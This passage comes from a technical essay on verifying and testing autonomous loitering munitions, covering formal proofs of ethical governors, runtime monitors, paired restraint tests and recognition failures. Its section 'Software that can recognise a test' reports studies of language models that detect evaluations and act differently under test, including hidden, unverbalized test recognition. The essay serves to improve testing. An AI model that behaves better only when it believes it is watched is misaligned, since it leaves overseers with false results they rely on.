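| 4 | The camera finds a lorry | Track | 2 | Yes |
| 5 | The software finds the stored permission | Permitted | 2 | Yes |
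| 6 | The munition dives | Released | 2 | Yes |

The condition fails at step 3, and the munition releases at step 6 even though no evidence about the lorry passed the threshold. A flight test with a single vehicle could not have exposed the mistake. Deleting the permission whenever the software returns to *search* would fix it, as would tying the permission to the track number, as Oktenli proposes. With the first fix, only nine combinations remain reachable, and none breaks the rule.

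However, the proof is about track numbers. If the tracking software gives the launcher's old number to the lorry, the repaired munition keeps its permission and dives at the lorry, even though the formula still holds.

Real software has far more states. Ten extra on/off variables can multiply the number of states by 1,024, so engineers leave out whatever they can. In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) argue that high-level decisions suit this kind of simplification because they rarely depend on exact sensor readings. The deciding software usually needs to know only whether a value has reached a threshold. In the model above, odds of 90:1 and 200:1 both count as "pass".

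### The ethical governor

One way to keep the rules small enough to check is to put them in a separate component with a veto over the rest of the software. In 2009, Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, with US Army funding, built a prototype they called an ethical governor, which sits between a robot's control software and its weapons.

When the control software proposes an attack, the governor turns sensor and map data into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". It checks these against prohibitions and obligations from the law of war and the mission's rules of engagement. An attack goes ahead only if it breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it. Otherwise the robot continues its mission without firing. The governor recalculates the evidence for each proposed action, so new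 data can make it veto an attack it would have allowed a moment earlier.

Arkin's group demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it had authority to attack. The governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital and an apartment building, with a taxi parked nearby. The governor found a weapon and a release point that would spare both buildings, although the bomb might kill the people in the taxi. It approved the strike because the designers' table allowed low collateral damage for a target of that priority. The table and the figures for the weapons' effects were hypothetical.

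The demonstration showed that the veto worked when the inputs were correct. The design assumes that perception software can tell combatants from civilians and attach a sound measure of certainty, which is the hard part of the problem. The demonstration did not establish that the governor's code was correct in all cases. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, found the idea of a governor appealing but objected that nobody could be certain it would choose the most ethical option.

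It is unclear whether the governor had any effect on American weapons. Arkin told Paul Hyman, a science writer, that he had received little or no feedback after handing in the project, and that people would have to ask the Defense Department about any plans to use it. He told Robohub, a robotics website, that his group had also developed an "intervening" governor for health care.

### Proving what an agent will choose

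Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their colleagues set out to supply the missing proofs. They work with belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which are programs that store information about the world (beliefs), long-term goals (desires) and the goals they are currently pursuing (intentions). An agent's rules specify what to do given certain goals and beliefs, so a checker can examine why the agent acts as well as what it does.

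A traditional safety property is □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) replaces this with □B¬bad, where B stands for what the agent believes, so the proof only has to show that the agent never knowingly brings about something bad. The method lists every perception the agent could receive and has the checker try all combinations, without modelling how the world would produce them. The paper applies it to a search-and-rescue robot, satellites and a car's cruise control. For a munition, the method would cover sequences that few testers would think to try, such as a data link that returns for an instant just before release.

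The checker AJPF runs the agent's actual program rather than a simplified model of it. This removes the risk that the model and the program differ, but usually makes the check much slower.

In the 2015 work, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield verified a component much like the governor. It simulates the result of each action a robot could take and picks the least harmful, putting people's safety before the robot's. They placed a robot and two people on a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. At each step, each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole, and the robot could head one off by moving into their path.

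The checker could not prove that nobody would fall in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. It did prove that whenever the robot believed that a person was in danger and that it had a clear path to them, it never went on to believe that the person had fallen. This held even though the researchers calculated a 71.9% probability that the second person would fall into the hole under the same program.

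The grid model also predicted the results with real robots poorly. In the model, the first person never fell, so the robot always saved at least one person, and it saved both 28% of the time. In an earlier experiment with small physical robots standing in for the people, the rescuer saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The 2015 paper attributes the difference mainly to the crudeness of the grid, where the robot could reach any square in one step.

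Dennis, Fisher and Winfield also tested the component without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four bad outcomes, for a total of 65,536 cases. The checker proved that the component chose an action predicted to put a person in the hole only if every other action was also predicted to do so. This result is stronger for a designer because it doesn't depend on any particular surroundings, but it still depends on the predictions, and the component looks only one action ahead.

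*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) verified choices between whole plans rather than single actions. The group had begun this work before the tests on the grid. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), a planner proposed several plans and marked the ethical principles each would violate, and the agent ranked the plans by a fixed policy. The checker proved that the agent chose a plan that violated a principle only when all the alternatives were worse.

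Before release, a munition can always hold fire, so the weapon's designer should ask for a stronger proof than this, one that shows the munition never selects a prohibited attack, whatever the alternatives. Choosing the least bad plan suits the dive better, because a diverted munition has to come down somewhere.

The approach is still in use. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) advises engineers to put a system's main decisions in symbolic components such as BDI agents so that they can verify them. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) points to public code for verified examples, including a smart home and an unmanned aircraft. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) uses a different formalism, Petri nets, to verify models of ethical decisions under risk. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*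 (2026) recommends AJPF for robots in dangerous places, and suggests translating the formulas into ordinary language so that people without training in formal methods, who for a weapon would include the lawyers, can check them against the requirements.

### Turning the law into formulas

Kwik's warning about the difficulty of translating legal principles into specifications comes from someone who has attempted it. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, describe a hypothetical targeting system that follows the steps a commander takes. They write the rule of proportionality as

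IH / MA ≤ p

where IH is the expected incidental harm to civilians, MA the expected military advantage, and p a limit that somebody has to set. If an option exceeds the limit, the system classes it as illegal. Another formula selects the option with the least harm per unit of military advantage.

They also encode Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I, which requires attackers choosing between objectives that offer a similar military advantage to select the one likely to endanger civilians least. Their formula goes through every pair of targets. It selects the first if the two advantages are similar and the first would cause less harm, and otherwise it selects the second. If the advantages are not similar, the formula selects the second target whichever way round the pair is listed, so it ends up selecting both. The English version of the rule does not have this fault, so a lawyer who read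 only that version would not find it. A model checker would, but Kwik and his co-authors leave formal verification to later work.

Their hybrid system could use neural networks to identify objects, predict the results of each possible attack and score those results for harm and advantage. The networks would be trained on examples that people have scored. Explicit rules then carry out the legal tests, so a reviewer can see which test an attack failed. The tests continue until what they call the execution moment, after which nobody can undo the decision to use force. If an earlier assumption stops holding before then, the system must cancel the attack. For a loitering munition, the execution moment is the last time it can abort, rather than the launch. They list no separate module for cancelling, so the weapon would have to rerun the other tests whenever its data changed.

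Suppose p is 0.5, and the networks score an attack at 10 for advantage and 4 for harm. The ratio of harm to advantage is 0.4, so the attack passes. If the harm score leaves out the patients in a nearby clinic and should have been 9, the correct ratio is 0.9 and the attack should have failed, even though the legal rule was applied correctly to the scores it was given. Kwik and his co-authors accept that the learned half needs statistics on accuracy, while the rules need formal and legal verification.

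### What a proof about beliefs leaves out

A designer may be able to prove this about the munition's software:

□(B(civilian) → ¬release)

Whenever the software believes that a civilian is present, the munition does not release. What the family in the truck needs is

□(civilian → ¬release)

To get from the first formula to the second, the designer must also show that the software detects every civilian who is there. Detection depends on the camera, the light and the canvas over the back of the truck, so the designer cannot establish this by examining the decision rules.

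Fisher, Dennis and Webster say their guarantees cover a system's decisions but not its effects on the world, because nobody can model the world exactly. They add that people judge one another similarly. Someone who considers all the available information and competently makes the safest choice has acted safely, even if the result is bad. This kind of proof can distinguish a machine that knowingly chose a dangerous option from one that had the facts wrong.

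The distinction would matter to an investigator, and it resembles the legal duty to check targets, which is a duty of conduct. But the first formula is too lenient on weapons with poor sensors. A munition with mud on its lens will rarely register that a civilian is present, so it will satisfy the formula almost whatever it attacks, whereas a soldier who cannot see is expected to look again or hold fire.

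Designers can copy the soldier by requiring a positive belief:

□(release → B(clear))

The munition may now release only if its software, using working sensors and recent images, classifies the area as free of civilians. It therefore holds fire when data is missing, but still attacks if the software wrongly classifies the area as clear.

The designer also cannot avoid the problem by verifying the neural network that interprets the images. A proof needs a formula for what the network should recognise, and nobody can write a formula that defines "a civilian is present" in terms of pixels.

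### Runtime monitors and fallback actions

A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks the system during operation and can force a safe action. A simple monitor could compare the track number attached to a permission with the track number of the vehicle now in view, and block release if they differ. This would work even if the rest of the software were too complicated for a model checker to verify.

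Perception is harder to monitor because the monitor has no correct answer to check against either. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) attempted this with a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network trained on 40,000 images of clear mornings estimated the aircraft's position from camera images, but its estimates became badly wrong in heavy rain or snow. A second network had been trained to reconstruct clear-weather images, so a poor reconstruction suggested that an image was unfamiliar. When the reconstruction was poor enough, the monitor made the aircraft brake to a stop.

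To decide how strong a warning signal should trigger the alarm, they recorded 100 simulated runs in which they knew the aircraft's true position. For each run where perception failed, they noted the signal at the moment the position estimate's error first exceeded a set limit. They then used conformal prediction, which ranks a new signal among the recorded ones. If a new failure comes from the same conditions as 99 recorded failures, its signal is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It has a 1 in 100 chance of being the weakest, so an alarm set at the weakest recorded signal should miss about 1% of failures.

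In general, the probability that the aircraft stays on the runway throughout a run is at least

1 − δ − 1/(N + 1) − D

Here δ is the risk the designer chooses to accept and N is the number of recorded failures. D measures, from 0 to 1, how much conditions in use differ from those in the recordings. In 900 further runs under the same mix of conditions, the rate of missed failures stayed within the bound. With a total risk of 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of those the monitor stopped would otherwise have failed.

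The guarantee has several conditions, some of which would be hard for a munition to meet. At least one measurement must remain accurate when the camera fails. For the aircraft this was its speed, and a munition's motion sensors might provide such a measurement. Disturbances such as wind must stay within known limits. The vehicle must also have a state in which it is safe without perception, and the software must always be able to bring it to that state.

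A stopped aircraft is in such a state, but a munition cannot stop in mid-air. It would need an empty place to fly to and a route planned in advance. Sinha and colleagues show why advance planning matters with a simulated drone that had to cross a road. Their software slowed the drone until it could guarantee a safe landing on the far side. Software that looked for an escape only after the camera failed brought the drone down on the road. A diving munition has no escape after the last abort time. If that comes 5 seconds into an 8-second dive, a guarantee of this type could cover only the first 5 seconds.

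The method also cannot return to normal operation after an alarm, so a designer who wanted to restore permission, with hysteresis or otherwise, would need a further argument. *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (Chu, Garlan and colleagues, 2024) offers a recovery method for other machines. Designers write requirements with explicit time limits, and the software weakens these requirements as little as possible when conditions deteriorate and strengthens them again when conditions improve. In the paper's example, an underwater vehicle inspecting a pipeline must regain sight of it within 5 seconds, and the software extends the limit to 15 seconds in murky water.

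That is reasonable for a pipeline inspection. A munition could relax its search pattern in the same way, but it should not relax its conditions for attacking. If its software could extend the time allowed for an abort whenever visibility fell, it would weaken that safeguard when the munition was least able to see.

### The cost of bounding perception error

The best response to the problem of unnoticed civilians is to combine the two kinds of evidence. A proof would show that the munition never releases when its software indicates that a civilian is present, and a calibrated monitor would limit how often the software misses one without an alarm. Engineers could then state an upper limit on the risk of striking civilians. This approach is sound in principle, but establishing the limit requires substantial resources.

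To get the bound down to 5% with a monitor that doesn't sound the alarm every time, engineers need at least 20 recorded failures. They need 100 for 1% and 1,000 for 0.1%. If perception fails on one flight in 50, collecting 100 failures takes about 5,000 flights, and someone has to establish the truth about each flight. Simulation is cheaper, but the bound then applies to the simulator's conditions.

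The guarantee can also remove most of the weapon's usefulness. It holds however poor the warning signal is, because a poor signal makes the monitor raise more alarms. If canvas hides the passengers in a truck, the image is familiar and the warning signal is the same whether civilians or soldiers are underneath. To catch 95% of the covered trucks carrying civilians, the monitor would also have to raise the alarm for 95% of those carrying soldiers, and the munition would abort nearly every valid attack on a covered truck.

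D, the difference between the recorded conditions and those in use, further reduces the guarantee. If D is 0.3, a guarantee of 95% falls to 65%. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can put a tight limit on D without further assumptions, and they removed it from their own test by drawing the weather from the same distribution in calibration and in use. An army that expects an attack has good reason to change the conditions, for example by covering its trucks with canvas.

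## Tests on recorded data and in simulation

A proof about a munition's decision rules doesn't establish whether its software will detect a family in a truck. To find out, testers have to run the software on sensor data. The usual test gives a classifier a set of labelled images and counts the correct answers. This measures recognition at one moment, but not whether the munition holds fire when the data change. A munition could label 95% of images correctly and still complete every attack it began, if its software didn't use images received during the attack to reconsider the strike.

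### Paired scenarios

Testers can directly measure whether new information changes the munition's decision by running two scenarios that are identical until one fact changes. In the first run, the munition finds a rocket launcher on a forest track with nobody nearby, and should strike it. The second run is the same until 2 seconds into the dive, when a civilian walks up to the launcher, and the munition should abort. If it strikes in the first run and aborts in the second, the civilian's arrival likely caused the abort, since nothing else differed. A munition that holds fire only because its camera is dead would fail the first run. Some software gives different results on identical inputs, so testers should also repeat the unchanged run to see how often the decision varies by chance.

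A munition can still pass for the wrong reason, such as aborting whenever anything moves near the target, whether a civilian or a deer. Each pair therefore needs a control run in which an irrelevant fact changes at the same moment and the munition should still strike.

| Fact that changes | Expected response | Control, in which the munition should still strike |
|---|---|---|
| A civilian walks up to the launcher | Withhold or abort | A deer walks up to the launcher |
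| The crew get out and surrender | Withhold or abort | The crew get out and prepare to fire |
| The launcher disappears under trees and a lorry comes out | Drop the permission and search again | The launcher passes behind a signpost but stays in view |

Lawyers need to decide the expected responses before the test, because a simulator cannot supply them. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, notes that simulators can generate unusual cases but do not themselves determine whether to authorise the action a system proposes. If a launcher's crew surrenders, for example, the launcher remains a military objective but attackers may no longer target the crew, so the mission's rules have to specify whether the munition waits for the crew to move away.

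Recorded flights contain real dust and glare, but a recording doesn't respond to what the munition does. If the software turns the munition away 3 seconds into the dive, the video continues along the original path and no longer matches what the camera would see. A recording can therefore test the first decision, but testers need a simulator for whatever follows, such as whether the munition steers clear or attacks again. The recordings should be ones that the developers didn't use for training, and United States rules also provide for independent test datasets.

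Testers will rarely have two recorded flights that differ in a single fact, so they may have to add a civilian to the images digitally. The software might then react to traces of the editing rather than to the person. Adding a deer by the same method helps to check for this, because those images contain similar traces but no civilian.

Simulation introduces its own errors. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that the most faithful simulations run the system's actual software in real time, and warns that inaccurate timing can produce inaccurate behaviour. If the simulator delivers each image half a second sooner than the real camera would, a munition that steers clear of the launcher with 0.3 seconds to spare in simulation would hit it in a real flight.

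Researchers on self-driving cars already use a related design. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) ran six control systems through the same traffic conditions, routes and schedules of faults, with 108 runs per system. It recorded false rejections and recovery as well as the detection of infeasible missions. A restraint test instead compares how one system behaves in two almost identical situations.

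### What to measure

Suppose testers put four munitions through 100 sets of scenarios, each with an unchanged run, a run with a decisive change and a control run. These invented results are the number of correct decisions out of 100.

| Munition | Strikes in the unchanged run | Holds fire after a decisive change | Gets both of these right | Strikes despite an irrelevant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
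| Usually responds correctly | 92 | 88 | 80 | 89 |
| Never fires | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Aborts at almost any change | 92 | 97 | 89 | 15 |
| Ignores new data | 92 | 8 | 0 | 92 |

The munition that never fires has a perfect score for holding fire but scores zero in the column that requires both decisions to be right. The munition that ignores new data holds fire after a decisive change in 8 sets, but in those sets it failed to strike even without the change. Only the control runs distinguish the munition that usually responds correctly from the one that aborts at almost any change.

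The false engagement rate is the share of runs requiring restraint in which the munition strikes, and it is 12% for the first munition. The missed engagement rate is the share of runs justifying an attack in which the munition holds fire. The first munition held fire in 8 of the unchanged runs and 11 of the controls, or 9.5% of the 200 runs. The munition that aborts at almost any change has a false engagement rate of 3% but a missed engagement rate of 46.5%.

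Standard classification measures can hide these differences. The guidebook gives the example of a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which would be 99.99999% accurate but useless. Testers often use precision, the share of positive answers that are right, and recall, the share of real positives that the model finds. But as the Department of Defense points out, neither counts correct negatives. If testers added 1,000 runs with civilian lorries and the munition correctly held fire in all of them, its precision and recall would not change. Testers therefore have to report the false engagement rate separately when they test restraint.

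Testers also need to measure the delay from new evidence to abort, which runs from the first image that shows the change to the command to divert. In the 8-second dive, the last abort time was 5 seconds in, which allows half a second to process an image and 2.5 seconds to steer clear. But the software may wait until six images in a row show a civilian before it changes its classification, so that it doesn't react to a single bad image. It then needs 3 seconds for the images, and the last abort time moves up to 2.5 seconds into the dive. If the civilian comes into view at 3 seconds, the software orders an abort at 6 seconds, too late to prevent the strike. Testers can find the true limit by repeating the pair and moving the civilian's arrival a little later each time.

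The average abort delay can be misleading because it leaves out runs in which the munition never aborts. If a munition aborts after 1 second in half of the runs and never aborts in the others, the average is still 1 second. Testers should therefore also report the share of all runs that require an abort in which the munition aborts before the last abort time and steers clear.

To calculate calibration error, testers group classifications by confidence and find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. They then average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Suppose a classifier labels 900 vehicles with 70% confidence and gets 630 right, a gap of zero. It labels another 100 with 99% confidence and gets 90 right, a gap of 9 percentage points. The calibration error is only 0.9 points. But with a firing threshold of 98%, the munition attacks only vehicles in the second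 group, and one attack in ten is a mistake. Testers should report the error for the range of confidence in which the weapon fires.

### Permission state over time

Another measure, early return of permission, requires a longer test in which the sensors degrade and then recover. Testers plot two lines against time, one showing the actions the software currently allows and the other showing the actions the evidence justifies under the rules the designers declared in advance.

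Suppose the rules require 5 seconds of good data before permission to attack returns. Smoke drifts across the track, and the camera's view becomes inadequate at 14 seconds. The smoke thins for half a second at 25 seconds and clears for good at 40 seconds. The permission line should drop at 14 seconds and rise at 45. If it drops at 16 seconds, the munition has had permission for 2 seconds too long. If it rises at 25 seconds, permission has returned 20 seconds early, and if it never rises, the munition is no longer useful.

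In his essay for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli also wants testers to try pulsed interference. He wants them to update the software during a run to check whether old evidence still supports a permission under the new version.

Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, ran a test of this kind on simulated data. They generated 100 sequences of 100 steps each, in which a readiness score fell at step 40 and began to recover at step 60. Their policy lowered the system's level of authority at once if the score fell by more than 0.10 in one step, but needed three good readings in a row to raise the level by one. They compared it with a symmetric policy that needed three readings to raise or lower the level.

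When the score fell suddenly, their policy left the system with too much authority for an average of 0.8 of the 20 degraded steps, compared with 9.8 for the symmetric policy. They then spread the same fall over 5, 10 or 20 steps. Their policy left the system with too much authority for 18.9, 18.2 and 15.9 steps respectively, while the symmetric policy stayed at about 10. Except in 4 of the sequences with the 5-step fall, no single drop was large enough to trigger the immediate restriction, so their policy did nothing while readiness fell.

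A munition with the same rule would lose permission when thick smoke suddenly covered the camera, but could keep it as haze gradually thickened. A test with only sudden failures would miss this fault. Removing permission whenever a mandatory condition fails, as Oktenli proposes, avoids the fault because it depends on how bad the evidence is rather than how fast it got worse. Shihab and colleagues suggest combining the two triggers but haven't tested the combination.

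Their experiment had no weapon and no working AI agent, and the levels of authority did not correspond to real actions. They also defined excess authority using the same readiness score that drove the policy. For a munition, testers should base the second line on the actual conditions in the simulated scene. If the software mistakes haze for a clear view, a plot based on its estimate of visibility will not show the error.

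### Searching for rare failures

Designers will think to test smoke, but they may not think to test the combination of low sun, wet road and late arrival that makes the munition fail to detect a child. If such a combination occurs in one mission in 100,000, then 10,000 random simulations have about a 90% chance of never including it.

Automated search concentrates on the scenarios in which the software is most likely to fail. Testers choose which features can vary, such as the height of the sun, the density of smoke and the moment a civilian appears, and a score, such as the time left to steer clear when the software orders an abort. The search program runs a few hundred random scenarios, keeps those with the least time left and changes them slightly. If lowering the sun cuts the time from 2 seconds to 1, the program lowers the sun further and also tries making the civilian appear later.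 It continues until the abort comes too late and the munition strikes.

A Department of Defense guidebook describes a more elaborate approach, in which testers model how the features of a scenario affect performance, treating the software as a black box. They can use that model to find the most important conditions to test. The guidebook cautions that such approaches appear complex to implement. It also quotes the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, which recommended exploring thousands of cases in simulation and then testing the real system on unusual cases to check that its behaviour matches the simulation. That check is especially important when a program has searched for failures in simulation, because it may have found a flaw in the simulator rather than in the weapon.

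Suppose a search program runs 2,000 scenarios and finds 40 failures. The weapon's failure rate is not 2%, because the program chose scenarios that were close to failure. The 40 failures may all be small variations on one fault, and the count would rise if the program ran for longer.

To turn the result into a failure rate, testers have to estimate how common the dangerous conditions are. Suppose all 40 failures occur when the sun is very low and a civilian appears between 4 and 5 seconds into the dive. The testers run 1,000 random scenarios within those limits, and the weapon fails in 300 of them. If such conditions occur in 0.1% of missions, this fault causes failures in about 0.03% of missions. The total failure rate could be higher, because the search may have missed other faults. The 0.1% is also a judgement about future missions, and it would be far too low if a commander began launching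 attacks at dawn.

Search is still the better tool for repair. A designer can learn what to fix from a single confirmed failure and keep the scenario as a permanent test for later versions. A search that finds nothing provides little evidence about the failure rate. Estimating that rate requires random sampling and enough runs.

### Recognition and abstention in unfamiliar conditions

Published experiments on target recognition rarely test whether a system changes its decision. In most of them, the system classifies single images or short clips, but the results still show whether a weapon could detect the relevant change, and whether its confidence would fall when it couldn't detect it.

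In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network to identify 40 models of civilian vehicle in radar images. It was right 96.8% of the time on new images of the scenes used for training, but only 22.8% of the time on new scenes. Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. Shaya then trained the network on images with the vehicle blanked out. Using only the background, it still identified 75.6% of the vehicles in the familiar scenes, but 6.9% in the new ones. Training and testing on the vehicle alone raised accuracy in the new scenes from 22.8% to 30.8%, so the background had been causing errors there.

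Both runs in a paired scenario have the same background, so a munition that relies on the background may pass hundreds of pairs set on one forest track and fail on another. Testers need pairs from many places, and the results apply only to places like the ones tested.

In a separate experiment, Shaya varied the downward angle from which the radar viewed the vehicles. Average accuracy fell from 57% when the test angle differed by 15 degrees from the nearest training angle to 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. The viewing angle is normally known, so Shaya suggests referring an image to a human analyst when that angle is far from any in training. A munition could withhold fire on the same basis, without relying on the network's confidence, though Shaya did not test this rule.

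False alarms can also rise sharply. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) tested detectors on several sets of thermal images. On one set, the false discovery rate (the share of detections that are wrong) rose from 3% for a detector trained on that set to 76% when the training images came from a different set. The study also found that automatic changes in a camera's contrast could make a detector abruptly lose a drone. In the same way, a munition in a dive could lose a civilian it had just detected.

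Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, trained classifiers on radar images of cargo ships, tankers and fishing boats from one dataset and tested them on another. One classifier was 64.5% accurate, but it called nearly everything a cargo ship, much as a weapon that never fires responds the same way to every situation. It recognised 99.8% of the cargo ships and none of the tankers or fishing boats. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the results for the three types, was 33.3%, the same as guessing.

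Some studies cannot measure restraint because of how they define object classes. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) evaluated detectors for military use but merged cars and buses with tanks and military trucks into a single vehicle class, so a detector could get a perfect score without distinguishing a bus from a tank.

Poor recognition would be less dangerous if the software abstained, giving no answer, whenever it was likely to be wrong. The simplest method is to abstain when confidence is low, but several experiments suggest that this fails when conditions change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that interpret images of the Earth's surface. It measured how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, using a score that is zero when every wrong answer has lower confidence than every right one. The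 score worsened from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 on altered ones. Many of the new errors had high confidence, so abstaining on the least confident answers could not remove them.

A low calibration error is not enough to show that the weapon will hold fire in the right cases. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that a common method of rescaling confidence greatly reduced calibration error but did not improve the choice of cases on which to abstain. If a classifier mistakes a fire engine for a launcher with more confidence than it identifies a real launcher, the rescaling can lower both scores, but the fire engine's will still be higher.

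A system's confidence should also fall when it has less information. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) tested this by removing two-thirds of the frames from videos before asking Google's Gemini model about them. The model's confidence changed only modestly. Testers could run a similar test on a munition by deleting the images that show the target most clearly and checking that its permission to fire lapses.

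Objects missing from the training data are harder still to identify. In another of Shaya's experiments, the network was trained on images of 30 vehicle models from the test angle, but saw the other 10 only from an angle 45 degrees away. It correctly identified 9.0% of the test images of those 10 and labeled 89.5% as one of the 30. The network could not answer "unknown", and Shaya did not measure its confidence, so the experiment does not show how well an abstention rule would have worked.

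Awais and colleagues tested uncertainty scores for detecting unknown types of ship. They removed one type from training and measured how often an unknown ship received a higher score than a known one, where guessing would give 50%. With tankers removed, a score based on distance from the training examples reached 87.9% on one dataset but only 48.0% on the other. A designer who tested this score only on the first dataset would have had good reason to trust it, even though it failed on the second.

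Abstaining more often can let more attacks through. *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026) simulated a defence against drone swarms in which degraded sensors required a conservative rule for detection. Its best method of assigning defenders to drones prevented all breaches in only 27% of runs (95% confidence interval 18% to 36%), compared with 11% for a simpler method. The study links the low success rate to a shortage of high-confidence chances to engage, and the better method could not make up for the missing detections.

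These experiments give little support for relying on a classifier's confidence to decide when a munition should hold fire. Checks on known conditions, such as viewing angle or the age of an image, look more dependable because they do not require the classifier to recognise its own mistakes. However, they would not detect civilians under the canvas of a familiar-looking truck.

### Software that can recognise a test

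All of these tests rely on the software behaving the same way in a test as in use. A network that only classifies vehicles cannot recognize a test, but it may respond differently to simulated images because they look different from real ones. A general-purpose language model can infer that it is being tested from the wording of a task or from an implausible situation. If a developer used such a model to plan attacks or to decide whether to continue them, it might behave differently in tests than in use.

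In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published a study of language models trained not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The models were not weapons. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that the researchers intervened in the models' written reasoning and found that reasoning about being evaluated reduced the rate of covert actions. Some of the improvement measured after training may therefore have come from models recognising the test rather than from a lasting change in behaviour. The researchers also found that as reinforcement learning (training by reward) continued, models mentioned tests more often.

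Later results conflict. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, which found that mentioning a test had little effect on the answers of openly available reasoning models. Another study, by Aranguri and Bloom, found that mentioning a test made one model refuse more requests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. The size of the effect seems to depend on the model and the task, so a buyer cannot assume that a result for one model applies to another.

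A model may recognise a test without saying so, so searching its reasoning for mentions of a test is not a reliable check. Heidari and colleagues could use the internal activity of each of six models to distinguish test questions from ordinary conversations better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign that it had recognised a test, and the strength of the internal signal barely predicted which responses contained one. The online review *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic's Mythos model behaved as if it had recognised a test, with no sign of this in its reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to recognise tests without saying so, which gives researchers a known case for checking their detection methods.

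An experiment in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) shows that paired scenarios do not solve the problem. Chupilkin asked 20 language models to take the role of a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenarios covered every combination of five facts, each either low or high, including the probability of success and the number of civilian victims. Any two scenarios that differ in one fact form a pair, but no model received a new fact after answering.

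In half of the 12,800 trials, Chupilkin added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell in all 20 models. Without the sentence, the probability of success had the largest effect on 17 models and civilian victims had the largest effect on only three. Adding the sentence raised the number of models most affected by civilian victims to 12, mainly because the models gave less weight to success. The weight they gave to civilian victims did not clearly increase overall.

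A tester who ran only the trials with the added sentence would have concluded that concern for civilians guided most of the models. A weapon whose planning software responded to signs of a test could mislead testers in the same way, even if both runs in every pair contained the same signs. Chupilkin recommends varying those signs as part of the experiment. For a munition, testers could run each pair once as an obvious exercise and once with data formats, mission orders and images as close as possible to those of real operations. If the munition aborts less often in the realistic version, the lower figure better predicts how it will behave in use. If the two figures agree, the software may behave the same way whether or not it is being tested, or it may have detected the test from signs that the testers failed to remove.

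## Field trials and the number of trials needed

A live trial tests whether a real munition's camera, computer, radio and control surfaces work together in real weather, after a real crew has prepared them. A simulator copies each of these imperfectly. Its camera may have no dust on the lens, and its radio link may drop out less often than a real one at the edge of its range. But live trials are slow and expensive, so testers can run only a few, and a few successes are weaker evidence than most people expect.

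### What live trials add

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) divides an autonomous system's work into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A munition observes the road through its camera, orients itself by comparing the image with its target profile and map, decides whether to continue, and acts by steering. The guidebook warns that a delay or calibration error in one of these steps can grow into a serious problem in the others. Components that work well separately can therefore fail when combined, and testers who give the software only ideal inputs will overestimate how well it works.

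Suppose that in simulation a munition turns away from a family's truck with half a second to spare. In flight, vibration blurs some images, heat slows the computer, and cold stiffens the control surfaces. If each delays the turn by 0.2 seconds, the munition hits the truck, even though every component may have passed its own test.

The guidebook's tests for the decide step include abnormal conditions, limits on time and energy, and conflicts between behaviours. For example, a munition that is unsure about a truck should circle and look again, but if it is low on fuel it should head for empty ground where it can crash safely. Testers who always launch with a full tank would never see how the software resolves that conflict.

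The guidebook also cautions that testers can't judge a system properly without enough data on its internal states and decisions. In a restraint trial, the munition should therefore record the steering command as well as the image, the classification and the decision.

### The Golden Horde trials

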